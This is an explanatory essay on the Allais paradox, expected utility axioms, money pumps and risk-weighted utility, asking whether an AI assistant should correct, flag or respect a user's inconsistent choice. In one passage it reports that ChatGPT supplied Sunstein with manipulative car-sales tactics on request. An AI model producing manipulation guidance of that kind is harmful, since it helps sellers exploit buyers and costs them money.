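# When should an AI try to talk a user out of an inconsistent choice?

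## What an inconsistent choice is and how an assistant can respond

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what each option will bring. In expected utility theory, its standard account of rational choice, a person gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, for how much they want it, and ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Theorists derive this rule from a short list of consistency conditions on preferences, called axioms. Real people often break the axioms, and economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued since the early 1950s about whether that makes their choices wrong.

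The argument now matters in practice because people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about personal decisions. If an assistant notices that two of a user's choices conflict, it can argue for a change, point out the conflict, or simply help with what the user has chosen.

### Allais's two choices

Suppose a user describes two offers to an assistant and asks for help with both. The French economist Maurice Allais published the problem in 1953, and it remains the standard example of an inconsistent choice. The first offer is between A and B, the second between C and D:

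- A: $1 million for sure.
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

The user wants A and D, and has a reason for each. When A is available, even a 1% risk of getting nothing seems foolish. In the second offer, the user will probably get nothing anyway, so giving up one percentage point in the chance of winning seems worthwhile for a prize five times as large. Choosing the safe option in one pair and the risky option in the matched pair is the Allais pattern.

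No utility function allows it. Write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and set the utility of nothing at zero, which is only a choice of where the scale starts. Then:

- A over B means u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1), so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5).
- D over C means 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1).

The two lines contradict each other whatever the numbers are. Suppose u(1) is 1 and a person obeys the theory. If the person is cautious and $5 million is worth only 1.05 to them, B has an expected utility of 0.105 + 0.89 = 0.995, compared with 1 for A, and D has 0.105, compared with 0.11 for C. They take the safer option both times. If $5 million is worth 2 to them, they take the riskier option both times. The preference switches at 1.1 in both offers, so a person who wants A and D would have to value $5 million at both less than 1.1 and more than 1.1.

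### The axioms

The source of the conflict is easier to see in a lottery with 100 tickets and the same odds. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) uses a version with half of Allais's sums. With his full sums, the payoffs are as follows.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
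| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. The two offers differ only in the last column, where both options within each offer pay the same amount. Under the American statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, events in which two options give the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. So a user who takes A should also take C.

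Pawitan and Lee illustrate the principle with a three-horse race. One bet pays $100 if the first horse wins, and another pays $100 if the second horse wins. If both bets are changed to also pay $100 if the third horse wins, anyone who preferred the first bet should still prefer it, since the change adds the same payoff to both.

The independence axiom is the same idea for gambles with known probabilities. If you prefer one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion should not reverse the preference. Someone who prefers a bookshop voucher to a cinema voucher should also prefer a coin flip for the bookshop voucher to a coin flip for the cinema voucher. Allais's offers are mixtures of this kind. Both give the user an 11% chance of facing the same choice, between $1 million and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. In the other 89% of cases, the first offer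 pays $1 million whatever the user chooses, and the second pays nothing. The Allais pattern most directly breaks the condition that swapping one shared component for another should not change the preference. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) call this condition branch independence in *When Choices Are Mistakes*.

Transitivity requires that if a user prefers a flat near work to one near the park, and the one near the park to one near the station, they also prefer the flat near work to the one near the station. Stefánsson observes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that few people question transitivity as a requirement of rationality, whereas independence has drawn extensive criticism.

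Dominance is even harder to reject. A person should choose one gamble over another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some amount. A coin flip that pays $20 on heads and $10 on tails dominates one that pays $20 on heads and $5 on tails, because the first guarantees at least $10 and the second gives only an even chance of that much. People easily confuse dominance with the sure-thing principle, partly because of Savage's own illustration. He described a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election, would also buy it if the Democrats won, and so decides to buy. Pawitan and Lee point out that this is dominance, since the businessman compares only two acts, buying and not buying, and finds one better in every case. The sure-thing principle links the choice between one pair of acts to the choice between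 another pair, and in Allais's problem neither option in a pair dominates the other. A person can therefore fully accept the businessman's reasoning and still want A and D.

Some choices are inconsistent even though the gamble stays the same. A surgeon tells one patient that 90% of people survive an operation and tells another that 10% die. Both statements give the same odds. If a patient would agree to the operation after hearing the first but refuse after hearing the second, that is a framing effect, a change of choice caused by wording alone. The best-known laboratory case, the "disease problem" of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, uses the same contrast between lives saved and lives lost. Such a change violates expected utility theory, in which choices depend only on outcomes and their probabilities.

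### What does not break an axiom

A user who believes that B carries a 10% risk of nothing has the odds wrong. An assistant should correct this error whatever view it takes of the axioms, because the user is trying to choose between the actual offers. The Allais pattern may disappear once the user has the correct figures. If it does not, the question about consistency remains.

A change of mind is not inconsistent either, because the axioms only constrain preferences that a person holds at the same time. Someone who would take the sure million in March, then inherits a house and would take the gamble in September, has new preferences.

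People also waver without any such reason. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites several experiments in which individuals chose differently in apparently identical situations only moments apart. Such random wavering can look like a systematic reversal, which makes violations harder to count. The paper studies the common ratio effect, a simpler relative of the Allais pattern. People showing this effect prefer a sure payment to a larger risky one but switch when both probabilities shrink by the same factor. For example, someone might choose $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000, but then choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. An earlier survey had found evidence of the effect in 78% of 143 studies. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied a stricter test, which treats an option as preferred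 only if people choose it more than half the time, and found the effect in 41% of those studies and its reverse in 7%. In a newer set of experiments with a wider range of sums and probabilities, the effect and its reverse each appeared about 10% of the time. The effect is real and common, but it depends a good deal on the particular gambles, and a single reversal gives an assistant fairly weak evidence of a settled inconsistency.

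An unusual taste for risk is the easiest of these to mistake for irrationality. A user who refuses an even chance of winning or losing £5,000 breaks no axiom. Stefánsson explains that if each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, losing £5,000 lowers the user's utility more than winning £5,000 raises it. A person who loves risk has a utility function that bends the other way, so each extra pound adds more utility than the one before. Even someone who both gambles and insures their house can be consistent, as the economists Milton Friedman and Savage showed in 1948 with a utility function that bends one way for small sums and the other way for large ones.

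This freedom is limited, though, because the same utility function has to apply to bets of every size. Stefánsson describes a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about a person who maximises expected utility and who, however rich or poor, would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $105. That person must also refuse a coin flip between losing $2,000 and winning any sum, however large. Many people would refuse the small bet and gladly take the large one, and neither decision looks odd by itself.

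### Mistakes and intentional violations

Suppose the user has the odds right, is not wavering and still wants A and D. Choosing both violates the sure-thing principle, but that alone does not make it a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would abandon it after understanding the full implications of both the axiom and their own choices. A violation is intentional if the person sees the conflict, keeps their choices and rejects the axiom.

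Two users can therefore make the same choices when only one of them has made a mistake. Suppose both are shown the ticket table. One says that tickets 12 to 100 had been a distraction and switches to C, so the original choice was a mistake. The other says that drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain million would be miserable in a way that drawing it in the second offer would not, because there they never had the million to lose, and that a rule that leaves this out is a bad rule. The second user's choices are intentional even if they weren't thinking about axioms when choosing, since Nielsen and Rehbeck say explicitly that the deviation need not be conscious. The classification depends on how the person responds once they understand the conflict. A person may also want to keep both the axiom and the choices that break it, which fits neither description.

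Under this definition, the person judges whether they made an error, but the definition doesn't settle how to correct it. Savage first chose the Allais pattern, then gave up the gamble in the second offer. Pawitan and Lee ask why he changed that choice and not the other. The sure-thing principle doesn't settle this, because A with C and B with D satisfy it equally well. The right correction depends on whether $5 million is worth more or less to the person than 1.1 times the value they place on $1 million, which few people could say.

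### Three responses

An assistant corrects a user when it argues for changing the choice. For example, it might say, "I would take the gamble in the first offer too, because the 89 tickets that make it feel different pay the same whichever option you pick." To correct the user, the assistant has to find the conflict and decide how to resolve it.

Flagging means showing the user the conflict without favouring a resolution. For example, the assistant might say, "Your two choices conflict with a rule that some people want to follow and others reject. Shall I show you how they conflict before you decide?"

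An assistant respects a choice by helping the user with it as made. For example, it might say, "You're taking the sure million in the first offer and the chance of $5 million in the second, so here is what to plan for in each case." Respect is different from sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with or flatter the user. An assistant can help with the choice without calling it consistent, and it should answer truthfully if the user asks whether it is.

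The way a user asks is only a limited guide to how an assistant should respond. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) classifies the personal questions that people put to AI models. Some requests treat the model as a decision-maker and seek a single definitive answer, while others treat it as a strategist, such as by asking for a good place to start. A user who asks "Which should I take?" seems to invite an opinion. But when 52 volunteers donated their chat histories and saw an analysis of them, they found they had underestimated how often they sought judgments and decisions from the model, and many said they wanted to do so less. The group was small, but the finding suggests that a request for a verdict does not always show what the user would want on reflection.

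Developers have begun to write rules for this situation. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave, now organised around five values, including human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the relevant passage. It allows a model to raise consequences the user has overlooked and to help the user reflect, for instance before sending an angry email. It does not allow the model to treat its prediction of what the user will conclude as a decision the user has already made. This wording fits flagging best. Mowshowitz's blunter paraphrase is closer to correcting, since in it the model warns people that they are being foolish and then lets them go ahead. Both versions leave the final choice to the user, as do all three responses.

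### Where the positions part

The disagreement over which response is best turns largely on four questions of fact.

1. Do people regard such choices as mistakes? If most users would give up the Allais pattern on understanding it, an assistant that argues for consistency is helping them do what they already want. If most would keep it, the assistant is pressing a theory on them.
2. Does argument reveal what people want, or change it? A user who switches from D to C after a persuasive explanation may have discovered an error. The user may also have gone along with a confident adviser, in which case the new choice is no better a guide to their wishes than the old one.
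3. How far do AI models move people? If users mostly ignore a model's opinion, correcting does little harm and little good. If a few sentences are enough to shift them, even a flag may push, depending on how the assistant words it.
4. Can a model tell a mistake from a preference? The choices alone may not settle even which axiom the user has broken. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites an analysis by the philosopher Isaac Levi on which people who choose the Allais pattern keep independence and give up a different assumption, that a person can rank any two options. And *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that choices of this type can satisfy independence after all, provided that the description of an outcome includes what the person would have received from the other option. A user who dreads losing a certain million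 may be consistent about outcomes that the assistant has described too thinly.

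## The case for correcting the choice

Savage faced this question about his own choices and concluded that one of them was wrong. In May 1952 he presented the axioms of his version of expected utility theory at a symposium on risk in Paris. Allais put the two offers to him during a lunch break, and Savage's answers broke one of those axioms (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020, *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*).

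In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) held that anyone whose preferences still conflict with the sure-thing principle after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle, because such a discrepancy is unacceptable in a theory of how people ought to choose. When his own choices conflicted with the principle, he kept the principle and gave up one of the choices. An assistant could present his reasons to a user almost unchanged.

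### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage worked from the hundred-ticket lottery, with half of Allais's sums.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2.5 million | nothing |

At lunch he had chosen A and D. With the table in front of him, he reasoned like this:

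1. If the draw turns up any ticket from 12 to 100, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. In those 89 cases his choice makes no difference.
2. He therefore looks only at tickets 1 to 11, where the two offers are exactly parallel.
3. Both choices now depend on a single question. Would he exchange an outright gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million?
4. He consults his own taste and finds that he would keep the gift.
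5. So he prefers A to B, as he did at lunch, and C to D, which reverses his other answer.

Savage thought there was a case for applying the third step to everyone, but that the fourth was purely personal. An assistant can therefore argue for the first three steps without knowing anything about the user, but only the user can supply the fourth. A careful assistant might say, "Suppose you knew that one of tickets 1 to 11 would come up. Would you take the sure money or the gamble? Your answer should settle both offers."

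Savage admitted that he still felt drawn to his original choices, and that in one important sense a preference, being subjective, cannot be wrong. But he wrote that by switching to C "I have corrected an error", and he illustrated this with an example that involves no risk. A man is buying a car for $2,134.56. A radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling next to such a sum, so he is tempted to order it. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it. The radio and its price are the same in both cases, but the price had looked small next to the price of the car. Most people in his position would thank whoever pointed this out.

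Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage reaches his new preference by thinking about the tickets and the prizes, not by arguing that rationality requires him to switch. This makes his reasoning easier to use with other people. An assistant can talk through the options in the same way, and a user who has never heard of the sure-thing principle can follow every step.

### Paying for nothing

A user who sees the inconsistency may still ask what harm it does. Decision theorists' standard reply is the money pump, a series of trades that the person accepts one by one and that together leave them definitely worse off.

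*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the first published example of a money pump, from 1955. An academic is offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year but would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes the academic has lost $60 and is back to the original contract, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

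Those preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. The common ratio effect violates independence and can also cost money. Suppose someone prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, and would pay $10 to get the preferred option in either case. A trader can run the gambles in two stages. The first draw has a 25% chance of success, and if it succeeds, the person receives either $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. Before the first draw, these options amount to a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000.

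1. The person starts with the 25% chance of $3,000.
2. Before the first draw, the trader offers to replace it with the 20% chance of $4,000 for $10. The person prefers that gamble and pays.
3. Three times in four the first draw fails. The person wins nothing, as they would have done anyway, and is $10 poorer.
4. If the draw succeeds, the person holds an 80% chance of $4,000. The trader now offers $3,000 for sure, for another $10. The person prefers the sure sum and pays again.

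The person who pays twice ends up back with the original gamble and receives $2,980 instead of $3,000. Someone who refused every trade would have done better whatever happened, by $12.50 on average. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, on the rationality essay website Read the Sequences, the person pays a penny to throw a switch before noon and another penny to throw it back afterwards.

This trader succeeds only against someone who does not look ahead. A person who knows that they will take the sure $3,000 later can see that the first $10 buys nothing. Gustafsson accepts this objection. A money pump shows a fault in someone's preferences only if the person knows the whole series of offers in advance, since anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do. So he uses a money pump that works on people who do look ahead.

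This time the person starts with the 20% chance of $4,000, again in two stages. The trader offers to go away for $10. If the person declines and the first draw succeeds, the trader will offer $3,000 for sure in place of the 80% chance of $4,000, and the person knows they would accept. Declining therefore gives them a 25% chance of $3,000. They would rather pay $10 and keep the 20% chance of $4,000, so they pay. They could have kept the same gamble for free by turning down both offers, but they cannot trust themselves to turn down the second.

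Gustafsson has a similar trap for the Allais pattern. With the sums in Savage's table, a coin flip gives the user option C on heads and option B on tails. The user therefore has a 5% chance of $2.5 million, a 50% chance of $500,000 and a 45% chance of nothing. After the flip, the trader will offer to replace C with D, or B with A, for $200. A user with the Allais pattern would accept either offer. But a coin flip between D and A gives the same overall chances as one between C and B, so the user would pay $200 however the coin lands without improving those chances. A user who foresees this would pay $100 beforehand to make the trader leave. The argument assumes that the user prefers losing $100 to losing $200 when the odds are otherwise equal. Even the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle than this.

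Gustafsson aims to defend all of expected utility theory in this way, and the results vary by axiom. The axioms include completeness, which requires that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They also include continuity, which rules out infinitely strong preferences, such as refusing to take any risk of sudden death, however tiny, to get a second candy bar.

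| Axiom | Does a money pump support it? | Other axioms that the argument uses |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | None |
| Transitivity | Yes | Completeness |
| Independence | Yes | Completeness and transitivity |
| Continuity | Almost | All of the above |

When someone violates continuity, the trader can collect a fixed fee only by accepting some chance of having to hand over something valuable, though the trader can make that chance as small as they like. The argument for the full independence axiom depends on completeness and transitivity, but the traps for the common ratio effect and the Allais pattern do not.

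Gustafsson's arguments still rest on four assumptions. The first is that people predict their own later choices and take them into account. The second is that anyone who prefers one option to another would pay at least a small amount to get it. The third is that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what can still happen, and not on what the person planned earlier or might have had. Many defenders of the Allais pattern reject this third assumption, and some recommend "resolute choice", which means making a plan and sticking to it against one's later preferences. The fourth is that preferences are irrational if they would let a trader exploit the person in some possible situation, even if that situation never arises.

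### What people would want on reflection

Most users want a good outcome and have no interest in axioms. The usual reason for helping people with whatever they choose is that their choices are good evidence of what is good for them. That reason is much weaker when someone would reject the choice after a minute's thought. The man at the car dealership is about to sign for the radio, but he does not want it at that price. An AI that pointed out the $93.85 would help him spend his money as he thinks he should, rather than on a passing impression.

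Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Dietrich and colleagues quote them as writing, in their 1979 paper on the theory, that people normally correct inconsistent choices once they notice them, but often get no opportunity to notice. The economist Itzhak Gilboa counts a way of behaving as rational for a person if they would not wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Where people do wish to change, he thinks theorists should "preach" the classical theory, because it helps people make decisions that are better by their own judgment.

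An AI assistant is well placed to provide the missing opportunity. A user may describe both offers in one conversation, or months apart to an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. The assistant can draw the ticket table in a few seconds, when the user is about to decide. If the user's choice is a mistake in Nielsen and Rehbeck's sense, correcting it gives the user what they would ask for if they saw the problem. Staying silent out of respect for such a choice would protect a preference the user does not really hold.

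In *Brave New World?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) proposes the wide use of "choice engines", tools that ask people about themselves and their preferences and then recommend what to choose. A shopper might ask for a laptop that costs under $1,200 and weighs less than three pounds, and a language model could answer almost at once. Sunstein is mainly interested in engines that counter a lack of information and behavioural biases, such as framing effects, loss aversion and unrealistic optimism. He gives most attention to present bias, the habit of giving too little weight to future costs and benefits. A car buyer might refuse to pay $800 more for a model that would save $8,000 in fuel over ten years. One study he cites found that buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price.

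Sunstein's proposal allows for different amounts of pressure. An engine can offer a menu of suitable options, or mark one of them as best for the user. A moderately paternalistic engine, in his terms, adds information, extra clicks or an "are you sure you want to?" query before a choice it rates as poor. A highly paternalistic one forbids such choices or makes them very hard to reach. An assistant that tries to correct a choice falls in the middle of this range, because it argues against the choice but the user can still say no.

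Sunstein's best argument for using AI is that a message sent to everyone can miss the people making mistakes while it bothers or misleads everyone else. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who lack it, although the second group needs the help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. An assistant that knows a user's circumstances could instead speak up only when that user has probably made a mistake.

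The same evidence counts against an assistant that corrects every violation it finds, since it would repeat the labels' fault. Sunstein also warns that choice engines might know too little about a person's tastes, that language models show some human biases, and that self-interested designers could exploit people's weaknesses. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) still supports the idea, provided that people keep considerable freedom of choice and the law guards against deception and manipulation. The Cosmos Institute's reply, *Brave New Nudge*, objects that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. In its reading, Sunstein abandons the liberal premise that people are the best judges of their own choices and gives that role to a machine.

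Most of Sunstein's examples are also easier than Allais's. If a buyer has overlooked $8,000 of fuel costs, everyone can see which way the decision should move, assuming, as Sunstein does, that people have reason to care about their future selves. Even there, he insists that researchers must demonstrate present bias in each case, because some studies find that car buyers pay close attention to fuel economy. In the Allais pattern, by contrast, the user has read the odds correctly and overlooked nothing.

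### Few traders, and two ways to be consistent

Very few users will meet someone running a money pump. The trader has to know the user's preferences, control both stages of the gamble and make the offers in the right order. Gustafsson also cites research from 2016 which found that people do not let anyone pump them continuously. He does not see this as an objection, because he is arguing about whether the preferences are rational, and he thinks someone who revises them to escape has learned the lesson. But an assistant deciding whether to interrupt a user needs to know how much the user stands to lose. A user who faces only one of Allais's offers, once, has broken no axiom, and a trader cannot exploit that single choice.

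Theorists disagree about whether the money-pump argument succeeds even on its own terms. Dietrich and colleagues think Savage was wise to avoid such arguments, and they cite Robin Cubitt and Sugden, who argued in 2001 that money-pump arguments are invalid in general. Cubitt and Sugden suggested that one way to escape a money pump is never to begin a series of choices that could end in something one would not have chosen outright. Gustafsson replies that this policy does not help in his later money pumps, where reasoning backward from the final choice still leads the person to pay at the first step.

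Ordinary sellers are a more realistic threat than professional traders. In 2024 Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling people an expensive car. Its suggestions included quoting the monthly payment instead of the full price and letting customers take the car home so that they would hate to give it back. These tactics exploit the way people respond to wording and context, and they cost people money. An assistant could usefully warn a user about them, but the warning would concern a particular seller and purchase, and it would be just as useful to someone whose preferences broke no axiom.

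The harder problem with correcting a choice is that a violated axiom does not show which choice to change. Dietrich and colleagues give the example of a person who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Changing any one of these choices could make the person consistent. To single one out, an adviser needs evidence that it came from a mistake, such as a misread figure or a lapse of attention.

In Allais's problem, ordinary assumptions about money may well favour giving up A for B, the change that Savage did not make. Suppose that a user has $50,000 in savings and that their utility rises with the logarithm of their wealth, as economists have often assumed since Daniel Bernoulli proposed it in the eighteenth century. Gaining $5 million is then worth about 1.5 times as much to them as gaining $1 million. The chance at $5 million is the better choice whenever this ratio is above 1.1, so this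 user should take it in both offers. An assistant that walked them through Savage's reasoning and also adopted his conclusion would steer them to the wrong choice.

When a user has the Allais pattern, expected utility theory counts one choice as right and the other as wrong, and correcting the wrong one gains exactly as much as changing the right one loses. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 2. The best choices are then B and D, with expected utilities of 1.09 and 0.20. The user's choices, A and D, give 1 and 0.20, so the inconsistency loses 0.09. If the assistant persuades the user to take C instead of D, the second figure drops to 0.11 and the total loss doubles to 0.18. Gain and loss are equal in this way for any utility of $5 million except exactly 1.1, where the two options in each pair are equally good. Correcting therefore helps on average only if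 the assistant picks the right direction more than half the time.

In the common ratio effect, a person could resolve the inconsistency by changing either choice, though the case looks easier at first. The second pair of gambles is a one-in-four chance of facing the first pair, so someone who would take the sure $3,000 in the first pair should, it seems, also take the 25% chance of $3,000 in the second. But someone who feels more certain about wanting the 20% chance of $4,000 can equally conclude that they should have turned down the sure $3,000.

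Savage's fourth step is the best answer available to someone who favours correcting. The assistant asks the user the one question on which both offers depend and uses the reply to decide which choice the user should give up. This avoids guessing, but it relies heavily on a single reply, and Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage's own answer at that step was as much a gut reaction as the choices he made at lunch.

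## The case for respecting the choice

Allais believed that a careful, rational person could well choose A and D. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) shows that hardly anyone at the Paris symposium needed convincing that real people disobey expected utility theory, although textbooks usually present Allais's problem as proof of this. The American economist Paul Samuelson, one of the theory's fiercest defenders there, conceded that it had little to do with how real people behave and defended it only as a standard for rational people. Allais agreed that the dispute was entirely about whether a rational person must obey the theory. If a rational person need not obey it, an assistant that argues a user out of A and D isn't correcting an error.

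### Certainty, and the judgement of careful people

Allais held that rationality requires only that a person rank the options in a consistent order, use objective probabilities where they exist, and respect dominance. Someone who chooses A and D can meet all three requirements. Expected utility theory requires more, and deriving it from axioms doesn't justify the extra requirement on its own, because its defenders must still show that rationality requires each axiom.

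Allais also had two reasons for rejecting independence. The first is that certainty has value. A very prudent person takes A because it guarantees a large sum. Neither C nor D guarantees anything, so the same person can go by the average payout, which is $500,000 for D and $110,000 for C. The second is that the value of one chance in a gamble depends on the others. In the ticket table, tickets 1 to 11 pay $1 million under both A and C, but they make the prize certain only under A, where the other 89 tickets pay the same. Under C, those 89 pay nothing. Savage set them aside before comparing the options, and Allais thought this removed something that matters.

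Mongin accepts these reasons but thinks they prove less than Allais wanted. Caring about certainty is a taste, much like being cautious with money, and the demand for consistency doesn't make such a taste rational or irrational. Allais was tempted to claim that a very prudent person would be irrational to obey independence. His reasons support only the weaker claim that choosing A and D is compatible with rationality, but that is enough for an assistant to respect the choice.

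Opponents could say that his short list assumed what he wanted to prove, so Allais also proposed an "experimental definition of rationality", which meant finding people whom everyone regards as rational and seeing how they choose. In 1952 he sent a questionnaire to selected correspondents and gave a shorter version to his Paris seminar. He published some of the results only in 1979, reporting that 46% of the answers to his problem violated expected utility theory. More than half of the people he picked therefore obeyed it, which suggests that careful people differ in how they choose.

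Mongin says that reputation is a poor test of rationality and reconstructs a better one from Allais's hints. On this test, a rational person tries to fit particular choices to general rules that they are prepared to answer for, and does not back down when an opponent challenges them. An experimenter can look for such people by asking subjects which rules they endorse and excluding anyone who keeps choosing against their own rules. A user might tell an assistant, "I take a guarantee when there is one, and otherwise I go for the bigger prize." A and D both follow from this general rule.

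### A theory in which both choices are best

In expected utility theory, what a person should choose depends on how much they want each outcome and how likely it is. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of choice adds a third factor, the weight the person gives to what happens in worse cases compared with better ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares this to dividing benefits fairly among one's possible future selves.

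Her rule is called risk-weighted expected utility. A gamble's value starts with the utility of its worst outcome, which is the least the person can get. Each step up to the next better outcome adds the extra utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that outcome or a better one and r is the person's risk function. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with an even chance of happening counts for only a quarter of its utility, so the person leans towards safety.

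Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, recalls the example from her earlier book, which uses r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. The four options then score as follows:

- A: 1, since the million is certain.
- B: (0.99² × 1) + (0.10² × 1) = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901. The first term is for getting at least $1 million and the second is for the further step up to $5 million.
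- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

A beats B, and D beats C, because the chance of winning is squared. Raising that chance from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. One percentage point therefore matters nearly ten times as much when it makes winning certain, which matches the prudent person's intuition.

With this risk function, A and D are the best choices for anyone who values $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million. That range includes the user with $50,000 in savings, for whom the ratio was about 1.5. That user was wrong to turn down B by expected utility, but under Buchak's rule they chose well both times, and an assistant that talked them into B would make them worse off. The apparent loss of 0.09 from choosing A exists only if r(p) = p.

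The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that a sum of money is itself a gamble. A million dollars might buy a house beside a lifelong friend or a house with lead in the soil. Spelling out these possibilities leaves expected utility unchanged, but it can change the value that Buchak's rule assigns. With utilities centred on 0, 1 and 2, they found that her rule yields the Allais pattern only if the person is almost certain that life would go better with the million than without it.

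Buchak replies that people facing a thought experiment take it at face value and treat the sums as stand-ins for things they value for their own sake. She also shows that the same pattern of choices appears under more realistic assumptions, in which $1 million mainly makes the worst outcomes less likely and $5 million is worth only 1.3 times as much. Her first reply is better, but it defends the reasoning behind A and D only in an idealised case, which is not the situation of a user deciding about real money.

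Another critic, James Joyce, argues that people can make the same choices because they overvalue losses and let the description of a problem decide what counts as a loss. He and Buchak both consider these habits irrational, and Buchak accepts that some people choose A and D because of them. She cites a 2003 study by Adam Oliver in which 14 of 38 people showed the Allais pattern in choices about health. Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons that fit her theory, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's account, and three mixed the two. The sample is tiny, but an assistant that respects every Allais pattern will probably respect some choices that have no good reason behind them.

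Even a defender of the standard theory may not object to the choices themselves. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2015) argues against Buchak's alternative on the ground that the standard theory can accommodate every preference hers allows.

### Regret

A user may take the sure million for a simpler reason, to avoid spending years thinking about having turned it down. Winning nothing is bad in either offer, but under B the user would also know that they could have had the money for certain. The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* gives this as part of its case that the Allais pattern is rational.

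A person could endorse avoiding regret as a reason for their choice, however long they reflected on it. The reason involves no mistake about the odds, and the regret would be as real as the money. Gustafsson holds that a lost opportunity is a sunk cost, and that it is irrational to care about one for its own sake. That may be good advice for someone who has already lost. Before the draw, though, the person can still avoid the regret, and doing so is no stranger than avoiding any other unpleasant experience.

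Whether regret can justify an inconsistent choice depends on what the person regrets. In regret theory, which Sugden and the economist Graham Loomes published in 1982, people compare what they got with what the other option would have given them. Dietrich and colleagues point out that which outcomes occur together therefore matters in regret theory but not in Savage's theory. In the ticket table, ticket 1 pays nothing under both B and D, and the rejected option would have paid $1 million in both offers. The regret is the same, so it cannot justify treating the two offers differently.

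If each gamble has its own separate draw, someone who wins nothing with B still knows that A would have paid, while someone who wins nothing with D knows that C would probably have paid nothing too. Regret of this kind can then support choosing A and D. An assistant that draws the ticket table to expose a conflict may therefore have changed the one feature of the offers that this user cares about. The table makes no such difference to a user who would regret giving up a guarantee, since only A offers one.

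### Keeping to a plan

Anyone who defends these preferences has to answer the money pump argument. *On The Independence Axiom* bases its answer on a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, who showed that people must satisfy independence if they carry out the plans they make and choose at each point based only on what can still happen. The essay keeps the first condition and gives up the second. This is resolute choice, a policy the philosopher Edward McClennen developed, in which a person picks the best plan for the whole series of decisions in advance and sticks to it.

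Suppose a trader charges $10 to go away, and will otherwise offer $3,000 for sure in place of the gamble if the first draw succeeds. Someone who expects to accept the $3,000 pays the $10, while a resolute person pays nothing because they plan to refuse the offer and then do so. The drawback is that, when the offer comes, they refuse something they would rather have. The essay compares this to honouring any commitment that has become inconvenient.

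The essay also claims that people can escape by predicting their later choices and planning around them. That does not work against this trader, because the person who predicts that they will give in is the one who pays.

Sometimes a plan needs no such resolve. Buchak discusses a man called Jacob, who values every dollar equally and has the risk function r(p) = p². One bookmaker will sell him a bet for 10 cents that pays $1 with a probability of 30%. A second will buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Jacob would refuse either offer on its own, since he would pay at most 9 cents for the bet and would want at least 51 cents to take the other side of it. But if he knows that both offers are coming, he can see that the best plan is to buy the bet and then sell it, for a certain profit of 40 cents. Once he owns the bet, he will want to sell it because that removes a risk. If he doesn't know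 about the second offer, he will miss the profit because he lacks information, not because his preferences are at fault.

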